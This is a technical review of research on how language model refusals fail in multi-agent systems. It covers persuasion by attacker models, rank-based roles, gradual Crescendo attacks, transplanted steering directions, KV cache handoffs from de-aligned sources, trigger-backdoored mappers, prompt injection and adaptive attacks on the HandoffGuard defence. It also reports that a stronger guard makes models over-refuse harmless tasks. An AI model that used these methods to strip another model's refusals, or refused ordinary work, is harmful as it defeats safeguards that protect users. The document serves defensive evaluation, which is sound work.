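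A simple countermeasure worked well in a small test. The team appended the same instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for harmful content or built up to it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten requests, only five of 900 messages led to an answer with the top harm score, and the average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. The team did not measure how many harmless conversations the instruction would disrupt.

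### Newer models

All nine targets were available by August 2025, when the preprint appeared, and their developers have since released newer models. Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested three later models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It asked them how to make regulated drugs, either plainly or using one of seven principles of persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. In a preliminary study of 28,000 conversations with the older GPT-4o mini, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 percent.

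The newer models were less open to persuasion, which raised their compliance by 16 points instead of 39. They still complied with the plain request about a third of the time, hardly less often than the older models. The experiment also did not include an attacker that reads a refusal and tries something else, which is what makes an attacking model dangerous. Operators cannot use either the 97 percent or the 16 points as an estimate for a current flagship model, and should run an attacker against the model they use.

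### The listener matters more than the speaker

Models change their answers easily even when none of them has been told to persuade the others. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters on 238,682 short texts. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether it was sarcastic, and whether the answer to a factual question was yes or no. None of the tasks involved a harmful request, so the study measures how models revise judgments, not how they refuse.

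Two models first answered separately. Where they disagreed, one (the listener) received the other's (the speaker's) answer and explanation, then answered again. The team repeated each round ten times and measured how far the exchange moved the listener's probabilities towards the speaker's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores were above 0.5. Scores varied more with the listener than with the speaker. Across models and tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility (a model's average score as listener) and 0.10 for persuasiveness (its average score as speaker).

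Models that answered consistently on their own were not necessarily harder to persuade. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in all ten solo runs for more than 97 percent of the texts in each task, yet it was the most susceptible listener throughout, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. gpt-oss-20b contradicted itself on 58 percent of the sarcasm texts but was the least susceptible on that task, at 0.28. When two models from the same family talked to each other, the larger one had no systematic advantage.

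In 7 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the task, the attempt at persuasion made the listener more committed to its first answer. This effect was strongest in Qwen 2.5 72B, and a tester who counted only successful persuasion would see only that the model was hard to persuade. Susceptibility also depended on which model was speaking, as gpt-oss-20b was more susceptible to a copy of itself than to other models, while Llama 3.3 70B was less susceptible to its own copy.

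A listener that adopts a correct answer has done the right thing, so susceptibility here is not in itself a defect. With a harmful request, however, being persuaded has no such benefit. It is an open question whether models that easily give up a label also easily give up a refusal. The figures of Hagendorff and colleagues partly fit the pattern that the listener matters more than the speaker. Their targets ranged from 2.9 to 90 percent, while three of the four attackers lay between 71 and 90 percent. But the fourth attacker, Qwen3 235B, failed against nearly every target, so a poor speaker can also make a large difference.

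It seems safe to generalize that repeating a plain request to a model does not test whether another model can persuade it to comply. A model that refuses ten times out of ten when asked alone may still give way once another model disagrees with it.

### Rank and role

Developers often give agents roles, such as a manager that assigns tasks and a worker that carries them out. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi tested how rank affects behaviour by giving pairs of agents professional roles of unequal status, such as school principal and teacher or judge and lawyer, and letting them talk over several turns. High-status agents were more persuasive, and low-status agents complied with unsafe requests more often.

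Status made a modest difference to persuasion in at least one model. According to PsyPost, a low-status agent persuaded the Qwen model 25 percent of the time, and a high-status agent with the same argument persuaded it nearly 31 percent of the time. PsyPost infers that safeguards could weaken if a user merely claims to be a judge or a doctor. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the researchers had also assigned the target its inferior role. An outside agent that claims authority over a target with no such role may have less effect.

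The effects of status were strongest early in the conversation, so they do not depend on slowly wearing the target down. Instructions in the prompt reduced persuasion and harmful compliance in some models but not in others. Model size affected the results, but preference training had no significant effect. Vijjini suggests in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that the models are copying the dynamics of human conversations in their training data. If he is right, more of the usual preference training may not help much, but the study did not test training aimed specifically at status.

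Two related studies concern persuasion and deference rather than refusal. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that copies of equally capable models deferred to each other very unequally when one had better credentials, with a gap of 35 percentage points in a sentiment task. When one model was more capable, capability affected deference more than status did, and a high-status label mainly made the stronger model defer less rather than making the weaker one defer more. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli et al., 2025), agents played a prisoner trying to persuade a guard. The guard's personality had a particularly strong influence on whether the prisoner succeeded, so the outcome again depended in large part on the listener.

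The easiest precaution for an operator is to avoid telling a model that it is subordinate to agents it has no reason to trust. If a design needs a hierarchy, the refusal tests should include it, because testing the same model in a neutral role may overstate how well its refusals hold up.

### Activations during a gradual attack

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the target model, which none of the experiments above did. It studies Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and uses the target's answers to work towards a harmful one. The targets were Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content.

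The team had an attacking model run Crescendo for ten harmful goals, with up to 20 attempts per goal. It succeeded in 64.2 percent of attempts against the original model and 54.2 percent against the defended one. The circuit breakers paper had reported an average of only 3.8 percent for single-message attacks that the defence had not seen in training. The two figures come from different attacks and judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. The defence also helped much more with some goals than others. The attack's success rate fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent for incendiary weapon instructions but stayed at about 23 percent for a drug recipe.

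To see how the conversation affected the model's activations, the team used five successful attacks, which they had carried out by hand because the automatic scoring was not always reliable. They fed the model the same final harmful answer each time with more of the preceding conversation, so any difference in the answer's activations had to come from the context. A classifier then labelled the activations at each token of the answer as harmful or benign. The team had trained it on ordinary single-message examples, where it was more than 99 percent accurate.

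The classifier labelled a smaller share of tokens as harmful when the context included more turns. In most of the five cases, the share fell sharply once the context included one earlier exchange. It rose again when the team replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content. The model thus processed the same words as more harmful or less harmful depending on what came before them. The team tentatively suggests that no single message in the conversation looks harmful enough to trigger refusal, so the model stays in a benign state until it has provided all the requested content.

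Who had written the earlier answers made little difference. When the team put the entire conversation into one user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. The researchers do not consider this a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's answers. Still, if an agent framework accepts a conversation history from another agent, there is no reason to assume the history is genuine.

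These results make it less certain that an operator can still detect harm after refusal has failed. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned once a jailbroken model had started writing, but they tested attacks that rewrite or disguise a single request. In the Crescendo conversations, the classifier rated most of the finished harmful answer as benign. The models and classifiers differ, so the findings do not contradict each other. But a detector checked only on single messages may well fail on a long conversation.

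Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the classifier may respond to some other difference between single messages and conversations rather than to harmfulness. They examined only five conversations, one attack and two closely related models.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

A conversation can also change which character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then computed a direction in the same way as one computes a refusal direction, by subtracting averages:

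v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation in other roles)

The team called this direction the Assistant Axis. A high value along it means the model is behaving as its usual assistant self, and a low value means it has moved towards some other character.

The team had other models play users in long conversations and tracked the value turn by turn. It stayed in the normal range during coding and writing tasks, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next answer's value, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the value had moved since the previous answer. Accumulated pressure may therefore matter less than the word "drift" suggests, and a model that receives an ordinary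 task after a strange conversation might return to normal quite quickly.

Drift from the assistant end makes harmful answers more likely but does not determine them. The researchers had a model answer a harmless question in some role, then asked it something harmful. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer lay at the assistant end, and became more common the further it lay from there. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The role itself accounted for some of the rest. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

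Lu and colleagues then used the axis as a defence, which they call activation capping. They choose a minimum value τ and correct an activation only when it falls below that value:

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. Suppose τ = 2 and v = (1, 0). The activation (4, 3) has a value of 4 along the axis, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (−1, 3) has a value of −1, so the minimum is −3 and the result is (2, 3). Ordinary steering would have moved both activations by the same amount, even though the first needed no correction. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, about the normal assistant's average, and applied the cap in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

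Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. This is promising, but the remaining risk is large. The prompts worked at least 65 percent of the time without capping, so more than a quarter still worked with it. The team also chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, which tends to make the figures look better than they would on new prompts.

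The protection can appear as harmless answers rather than more refusals. When the researchers simply steered models towards the assistant end, some refused slightly more, but more often the models answered the question harmlessly. For example, when asked how to disrupt a business that damages the environment, Llama suggested a boycott instead of vandalism. Measuring only the refusal rate would have missed most of the improvement. Capping has to run inside the software that serves the model, so it suits hosted models better than open-weight ones.

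### Whether the attacker aims at a direction

Text from another agent can change a target model's activations, and the same kinds of text make it refuse less often. An attacker can have both effects without knowing about an internal direction or trying to push the target along it, by keeping the wording that works and dropping the wording that doesn't. The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments saw only the target's replies.

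The evidence that the internal change causes the harmful answer is also stronger for role-play prompts than for gradual attacks. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations back towards the assistant end during role-play prompts, harmful answers became rarer, so position along the axis does seem to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded the activations during gradual attacks but did not push them back to see whether refusal returned. The shift towards the benign side could be why the attack works, or it could accompany a conversation that fools the model in some other way.

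Neither team used the refusal direction for these measurements. One used a classifier that separated harmful from benign examples, and the other used the Assistant Axis, which separates the default assistant from other characters. A defence that protects the refusal direction against ablation may therefore do nothing against persuasion. An operator needs to test it in full conversations with an adaptive attacker.

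## Testing refusal when one model supplies another's internal state

Agents can also pass each other internal state instead of text. If the two models differ, developers must first fit a map that translates one model's internal state into the other's. They fit these maps on harmless text, but the maps can still weaken refusal.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The simplest thing to translate is a single direction. Suppose that Wh + b approximates the target model's activation when the source model's activation is h. If someone adds a direction d to h, the translation changes by

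(W(h + d) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wd

The offset b cancels, so Wd is the direction in the target model's coordinates. W can be fitted on data that contains no harmful requests.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted maps between seven chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand general prompts and no refusal data. Their maps are not linear, so they translate in both directions. With f for the map from the target model's activations to the source model's, g for the map back, and r for the source model's refusal direction, the change they add to the target model is

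Δ = g(f(h) + αr) − g(f(h))

A negative α should weaken refusal. Taking the difference between two translations keeps most of the maps' own errors out of the result.

The team tested all 42 ordered pairs of models on 200 HarmBench requests and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Attack success ranged from 6.1 to 89.9 percent. The table gives each model's average over its six partners, in percent.

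| Model | Steered with other models' directions | Other models steered with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 70 |

Cheng and colleagues raised the attack success on Gemma from 0 to 80 percent with a direction computed in Gemma itself. Gemma therefore probably looks robust in the first column because the other model's direction translates poorly into it. A tester who had only directions taken from other models would overestimate Gemma's robustness.

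Directions from the two small Qwen models transferred poorly. In six pairs that used them, the attack worked best with a positive α, which should strengthen refusal, and its success rate stayed below 40 percent. The map seems to have lost the direction's meaning in these pairs, and the steering may have worked by disrupting the model generally.

The figures also depend on tuning. The team chose the strength α for each pair by trying values on 39 other harmful prompts. When they instead kept the strength that worked best in the source model, the success of Qwen2.5 7B's direction in Llama 3.2 1B fell from 89.9 to 31.7 percent. With these untuned strengths, a plain neural network gave the highest HarmBench success in 19 pairs, compared with 11 for the team's own map. The plain network was worse at reproducing activations, so a map's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much refusal it can remove.

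In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared borrowed directions with native ones, which are computed in the target model itself. They studied unsafe tool calls rather than refusals in text, because a model can decline in words and make the prohibited call in the same response. In one example, Ministral 3 14B refuses to screen out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, but with a direction from the 8-billion-parameter version, it proposes a tool call that does so.

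The team fitted linear maps on harmless tool-use prompts and tested each target model on 40 scenarios in five languages. They used the system prompt to instruct each target model to refuse unethical requests. The figures are percentage-point increases in unsafe tool calls.

| Source model and target model | Borrowed direction | Native direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
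| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

Neither kind of direction was reliably better. The Qwen result may reflect a shortage of data, since computing a native direction requires examples of the model's own unsafe calls and Qwen3.5 27B rarely makes any. If a model that rarely makes unsafe calls resists steering with its own direction, a tester should therefore also try a direction from a smaller model in the same family.

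The Llama result is harder to interpret. A control direction computed from shuffled labels, which should contain no information about safety, raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the borrowed direction did. Random directions had almost no effect in any of the three target models, but the shuffled direction is still a mixture of real activations, and Llama may be sensitive to many such mixtures. Language models assigned all the labels without human checks, and in an audit two of the judges disagreed on 59 percent of the Llama 70B cases.

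Borrowed directions give an attacker no new kind of access, because both methods need the target model's live activations, and anyone who has those can usually compute a direction from the target itself. They are still relevant because they show that a map fitted on harmless text can transfer a change in safety behaviour from one model to another. In a latent handoff, the operator deliberately installs a similar map and sends the entire context through it.

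### How a latent handoff works

In a latent handoff, a mapper translates the source model's KV cache into the target model's format. The target model then processes only the rest of the prompt and generates its answer, using the translated cache as if it had computed the cache itself.

NVIDIA's mapper is a large set of linear regressions, as Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*. For each layer of the target model, they select the source layers that best predict it and join the keys from those layers into one long vector x. They do the same for the values. Each attention head of the target model then has its own regression:

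k̂ = xW + b, with W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X comes from the source model and the matching row of Y from the target model, for the same token and with the averages subtracted. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The models encode a token's position by rotating its key, so the mapper undoes the source model's rotation and then applies the target model's. Fitting used 500 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each and took 47 to 87 minutes on eight GPUs.

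Between the 14- and 32-billion versions of Qwen3, the regressions explained 79 percent of the variation in the keys and 65 percent in the values, which was enough for the target model to keep 98 percent of its accuracy on five benchmarks. Four of the six model pairs kept at least 73 percent, and the other two kept 42 and 44 percent. These averages can also obscure large losses on individual tasks. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the target model kept 94 percent of its accuracy at completing everyday descriptions but only 18 percent on school mathematics.

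The regression minimises the average error over all the numbers in the cache and gives no special weight to the ones that matter for refusal. A mapper can therefore fit well and still lose part of the refusal signal. In simplified form, attention at the last token of the prompt computes

x̃ = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where the v are the stored values and the a are the attention weights. Suppose the values of two tokens have strengths 4 and 2 along the refusal direction, and each has a weight of 0.5. Attention then adds 3 to the refusal signal. If the mapper delivers strengths of 1 and 1, attention adds only 1. The target model's weights have not changed, but they now have much less of a signal to respond to.

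In Baser and colleagues' experiments, the target model processed only the last token before the answer, and everything else it could attend to came from the mapper. Its safety training had covered only caches it computed itself, so researchers need to test whether that training still works when the mapper supplies the cache.

### Refusal after a handoff

Baser and colleagues tested handoffs from a smaller to a larger model in three families: Qwen3 (14 to 32 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 to 8 billion) and Ministral 3 (8 to 14 billion). They used four mappers: NVIDIA's linear mapper, a neural-network version of it, CacheBridge (also linear) and SwaT, which can connect models that split text into different tokens. They fitted each mapper once on web text and once on chat conversations, which made 24 settings across the three families. For each request, they compared the target model's answer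 after the handoff with its answer when it processed the prompt itself.

In the first test, plain harmful requests passed through two ordinary safety-trained models, with no attack added. On 240 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 points. In seven of those 13, it was also significantly higher than the source model's own rate, so the target model had not simply taken on the source model's weaker refusal.

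They then replaced the source model with a de-aligned copy that anyone can download, and left the mapper and the target model unchanged. This time the rate rose in all 24 settings. The ranges below cover the eight mappers in each family, with changes in percentage points.

| Target model | Native attack success | Change with ordinary source | Change with de-aligned source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
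| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

The native attack success rates on this benchmark are high for plain requests, but the increase also appears on StrongREJECT. On its 313 requests, the target models' native rates were only 0.3 to 2.2 percent, and a de-aligned source raised attack success by 16.0 to 64.9 percentage points.

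Four of the eight Llama mappers made the target model significantly safer when the source was an ordinary model. The target refused about as many harmless prompts as before, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. Only two of the four improvements remained when the team sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely next token. The safety gains disappeared when the source was de-aligned, so an operator shouldn't count on them.

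The choice of source model explains the results much better than general damage to the target model does. A de-aligned source model raised attack success by 16 to 48 points more than an ordinary one did through the same mapper. Every mapper reduced the target's accuracy, by 3 to 14 points on MMLU and by up to 46 points on school mathematics. But the mappers that reduced mathematical accuracy more did not raise attack success more, and if anything they raised it less.

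The refusal direction offers a partial explanation. The team measured the target model's activation along this direction at the last token of the prompt, on a scale where 0 is its average for harmless prompts and 1 is its average for harmful ones. HarmBench requests scored 0.71 to 0.72 when the target model processed them itself. After a handoff from a de-aligned source, they scored 0.41 in Llama and Ministral and 0.20 in Qwen. The handoff weakened the refusal signal much as steering would, even though nobody had edited the target model.

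An attacker who already runs a de-aligned model can get harmful answers from it directly. The handoff lets them get answers from a larger model, which is usually more capable, and may also let them use the target agent's permissions. One de-aligned Qwen3 14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3 32B normally refuses, and Qwen3 32B answered 123 of them after the handoff. Baser and colleagues did not measure whether the larger model's answers were more useful than the smaller model's.

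A deployer could also adopt a de-aligned source by mistake and not notice, because a routine capability test would not reveal the problem. With such a source, Qwen3 32B still scored 69 percent on MMLU and 77 percent on school mathematics, close to its scores with an ordinary source.

### Other ways a handoff weakens refusal

Users of some coding assistants can switch models in the middle of a session. To imitate this, the team mapped a cache back and forth between two ordinary models up to six times before either answered. The attack success rate rose significantly in 16 of the 24 settings, by up to 38.8 points, although the requests were plain and both models had normal safety training. With one Qwen mapper, the attack success rate roughly doubled over two to five switches, from 20–22.5 to 36–39 percent, while MMLU scores stayed between 66 and 74 percent. The models wrote no text between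 switches. They would in a real session, which could make the effect weaker or stronger.

Known jailbreak wording also worked better after a handoff. One role-play prompt succeeded on 26.4 percent of requests when Qwen3 32B processed it directly, and on 54.7 percent after a handoff through NVIDIA's linear mapper. The largest increase for any published wording was 69.2 percentage points, in Llama. An attacker who knows the weights of both models and the mapper can optimise text against the whole path. This method reached a success rate of at least 90 percent in every family through one of the mappers, compared with at most 65 percent against the target model alone.

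Handing over to a smaller model was no safer than handing over to a larger one. When a de-aligned larger model handed over to a smaller one, the attack success rate again rose in all 24 settings, by 20.8 to 59.2 points. SwaT also allowed tests between model families, such as from Qwen to Llama. In all six of these tests, a de-aligned source raised attack success on StrongREJECT, by 12.1 to 77.3 points, though in two of them attack success on HarmBench did not change significantly.

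In 10 of 12 comparisons, fitting the mapper on conversations, the natural choice for an operator of a chat service, led to larger increases from jailbreak wording and from switching than fitting it on web text did. For de-aligned sources, the choice of data made no consistent difference.

The mapper can be malicious. Baser and colleagues built mappers that weaken refusal only when the prompt contains a trigger. In the Qwen family, attacks through one such mapper succeeded 38 to 49 percent of the time with the trigger, compared with 21 percent through a clean mapper. Without the trigger, the malicious mapper produced fewer harmful answers than the clean one, so an operator who compared the two on ordinary harmful requests would have chosen the malicious one. A mapper from an outside supplier therefore deserves as much suspicion as a model from one.

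### What the injection tests add

The same study also tested resistance to prompt injection, where a third party hides an instruction in a web page or document that an agent reads. This differs from refusal because the user's request is harmless, and the model should carry it out while ignoring the hidden instruction. The tests are still useful here because they include a control that separates the effect of the mapper from the effect of which model processes the text.

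The target model was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in a marked part of the prompt reserved for untrusted text. An ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model processed the user's task and the document, and Meta-SecAlign answered from that model's translated cache. The hidden instruction asked only that the answer start with a particular word, which made success easy to detect.

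| Who processed the text | Who answered | Hidden instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the defence | The same model | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, through eight mappers | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 1.9 to 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the defence, no mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% |

Seven of the eight mappers gave results of 12.5 to 44.2 percent. The other gave 1.9 percent, but this does not show resistance, because the target model often refused the user's whole request with that mapper.

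The last row is the control. Meta-SecAlign and the undefended Llama share an architecture, so one can use the other's cache without translation. This run had no mapping error, and the model's general abilities stayed close to normal, but almost all of the protection was gone. The defence must therefore work mainly while the model processes the untrusted text and hardly at all while it writes the answer, so a more accurate mapper would not restore the protection.

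This also affects operators who don't use mappers. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) lists DroidSpeak, which shares caches between differently fine-tuned versions of the same model. If one version has a defence and another processes the text, the operator has the same setup as the control experiment.

Baser and colleagues report no such control for refusal, so it is less certain how much of the damage comes from the mapper and how much from the source model. The large gap between ordinary and de-aligned sources suggests that the source model's processing matters most for refusal too. No published mapper yet lets the main model process the trusted instructions itself and take only the untrusted document as a cache. Operators may hope for this arrangement, but the control result makes it doubtful that it would preserve an injection defence.

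### Repairing the translated cache

The team tested three defences that don't change the target model's weights. The first, mapper alignment, fits the mapper on data that also includes conversations ending in a refusal. With 500 such conversations, a de-aligned source's attack success in Qwen fell from 51.6 to about 32 percent. This removed about 60 percent of the increase over the native rate of 20.5 percent, while barely reducing text quality. The rest is hard to remove this way because the mapper translates whatever the source model has computed, including its readiness to comply.

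VReparo, which other researchers developed for sharing caches between models, corrects the stored values after translation. It learns a linear correction with an offset for every layer and attention head, which moves the values closer to the ones the target model would have computed. It worked well against the role-play prompt, reducing attack success in Qwen from 54.7 to 27.7 percent, about the native level. It mostly failed against a de-aligned source, where attack success still reached 56.2 percent in Qwen and 58.8 percent in Llama. It also reduced the score on school mathematics from 42.8 to 5.6 percent with one Llama mapper. Neither VReparo nor mapper alignment includes an attacker in its training.

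Baser and colleagues therefore designed HandoffGuard, a small network that corrects both keys and values and learns from examples of the attack. For each token and layer it computes

[k; v] ← [k; v] + s · U g(D [k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

The matrix D compresses the key and value to 64 numbers, g is a simple nonlinear function, U expands the result to full size, and s scales it to match the token's vectors. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. For Ministral, the guard has about 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the mapper's size. On long prompts, the guard takes 3.6 to 8.2 percent of the time the target model would take to process the prompt itself, so most of the time saved by the handoff remains.

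The training does not reward refusal as such. For each prompt x, the team recorded the target model's native reply y, and then trained the guard to minimise

Σ KL( P(next token | x, y so far) ‖ P(next token | corrected cache, y so far) )

over the first 32 tokens of the reply. KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. On a harmful request the native reply is usually a refusal, and on a harmless one it is an answer, so the guard learns to bring back whichever the target model would have given. It also learns to bring back the target model's own mistakes, which is why the native rate is the natural goal.

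The standard version alternates between an ordinary and a de-aligned source model during training. A stronger version also disturbs the source model's input vectors to push the target model towards complying, an idea from latent adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeed with a de-aligned source model. In the last column, the attacker has trained the source model further to get past the stronger version.

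| Target model | Native | No guard | Standard guard | Stronger guard | Attacker trained against stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 | 16.2 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 75.0 |

The standard guard brought all three models within 4.5 points of their native rates. It lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by at most 1.2 points. The stronger guard brought rates below native levels, but partly by making the models refuse too much. With it, Llama's refusals on XSTest rose from 6.8 to 14.0 percent, and Llama refused 87.4 percent of harmless requests phrased as role-play. The standard guard is the better default for most operators, and the team also recommends it.

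These results cover only the de-aligned models that the guards had trained against. Changing the mapper can also weaken the protection. In Qwen, the stronger guard let through 33.8 percent with a different mapper, and retraining reduced this to 19.6 percent. In Llama, both guards made one type of jailbreak wording more successful than it was natively.

HandoffGuard did not restore the injection defence either. With the standard guard, Meta-SecAlign followed 10.0 percent of hidden instructions instead of 29.6 percent, and with the stronger guard it followed none. But the stronger guard did so by making the model refuse the user's own task, such as summarising a page, in 94 percent of cases with a hidden instruction and 18 percent of cases without one.

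### A normal refusal reading with a harmful answer

The last column of the table comes from an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the guard's weights and trained the de-aligned source model so that, after mapper and guard, the target model would begin its answer by agreeing. This raised attack success to between 73 and 88 percent. When an attacker trained the source model the same way but without the guard, the guard still held attack success to 12.1 percent in Qwen and 9.2 percent in Llama. The attack therefore depends on knowing the guard's weights, which gives an operator a good reason to keep them secret. Anyone who publishes the guard with an open-weight model has to assume that this protection is gone.

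The result is more worrying because the target model complied with the adaptive attack even though its refusal reading was high. With an ordinary de-aligned source, the stronger guard restored the reading at the last prompt token to between 0.68 and 0.76, about its native level, and the target refused again. Under the adaptive attack, the reading was 0.71 to 0.81. The attacker had left the refusal signal alone and used the cache to make the target very likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The effect resembles prefilling, except that the prompt contains no supplied words for a filter to find.

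A normal reading along the refusal direction is therefore not evidence that a model will refuse, because other information in the cache can outweigh it. An operator who monitors only this reading would catch the ordinary de-aligned source but miss the adapted one. A defence that only restores the reading could still let harmful answers through, so testers have to judge the model's answers directly.

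The high reading suggests that the target model still represented the request as harmful, so an operator might be able to detect the attack by looking for answers that begin by complying while the reading is high. Baser and colleagues did not test such a detector, and an attacker who knew about it could train against it too.

### Lying agents and leaking caches

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) examines agents that share caches and run the same base model. It proposes signed records that let a coordinating agent check which specialist agent sent a cache and whether anyone altered it on the way. This would stop an outsider from substituting a cache, but it would not help a deployer who chose a de-aligned source model by mistake, because that model's caches would carry a valid signature.

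Shared caches also reveal the text behind them. Baser and colleagues reconstructed prompts from translated caches, using only the caches and the public target model. With NVIDIA's linear mapper for Qwen, they recovered 94.6 percent of the tokens and every private detail, such as names and diagnoses, in 500 invented records. Better mapping will not solve this, because a useful mapper has to reproduce the target model's first layer, where each token's key and value depend on little besides the token itself. LCGuard, another 2026 proposal, has the sender transform a cache so that the input is harder to reconstruct. Until tests show that such methods work with mappers, operators should protect a cache as carefully as the text it came from.

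### How common such handoffs are

Few operators are likely to face this problem today, because commercial services are only beginning to use translated caches. Coding assistants that delegate work to cheaper models pass the results back as text. All four mapper types in the study date from 2026. Baser and colleagues tested open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, not deployed products.

Operators could still adopt mappers quickly, because they save a lot of computation and can be added without retraining either model. Those who do should repeat the refusal tests on the whole path, with the actual source model and mapper, and again whenever either changes. If that is too expensive, the operator can have the target model process the original text itself. This loses the savings in computation, but the existing safety tests still apply.

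## How much refusal remains under different attacks and in different models

A model can keep its refusals under one attack and lose nearly all of them under another. In Young's tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3 percent of 972 harmful prompts before any editing, 90.1 percent after one permanent weight edit, and 0.6 percent after a different one. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the prompts and the attacker's effort.

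### What each attack changes

In ordinary prompting, the tester sends an unaltered harmful request and does nothing else. Young's ten unedited models refused between 55.7 and 89.9 percent of the same prompts. The result also depends heavily on the choice of requests. Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate was 43 percentage points higher than the older Qwen2.5-32B's on 200 requests for malicious code, but only 5 points higher on the 772 prompts from public benchmarks.

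Adversarial prompting changes the request or the conversation around it, and prefilling changes the start of the answer. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs, and a weight edit changes the model file.

Neither Young nor the studies of steering and ablation described below tested prefilling. The nearest evidence is Yang and colleagues' experiment with inserting reasoning from a steered run, which covered only one model. Publishers of open-weight models should test prefilling separately, because anyone who runs such a model can prefill its answers.

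### Current models under adversarial prompts

Recent tests of leading models use different measures, so their results can't be compared directly. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

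An attacking model can try many times, so it may succeed even at these low rates. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts on Gemini or 50 on Astra, since 1 − 0.943¹² and 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ are both about 0.5. Fifty attempts are not unusual for an automated agent. But real attempts are not independent. Some requests may never succeed, an attacker can learn from earlier failures, and a provider may notice the attempts and close the account.

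*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of four leading models tested under identical conditions in mid-2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each reliably jailbroken for under 300 dollars, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A larger budget or a different method might still jailbreak the last two, but the test shows that models released at about the same time can differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks.

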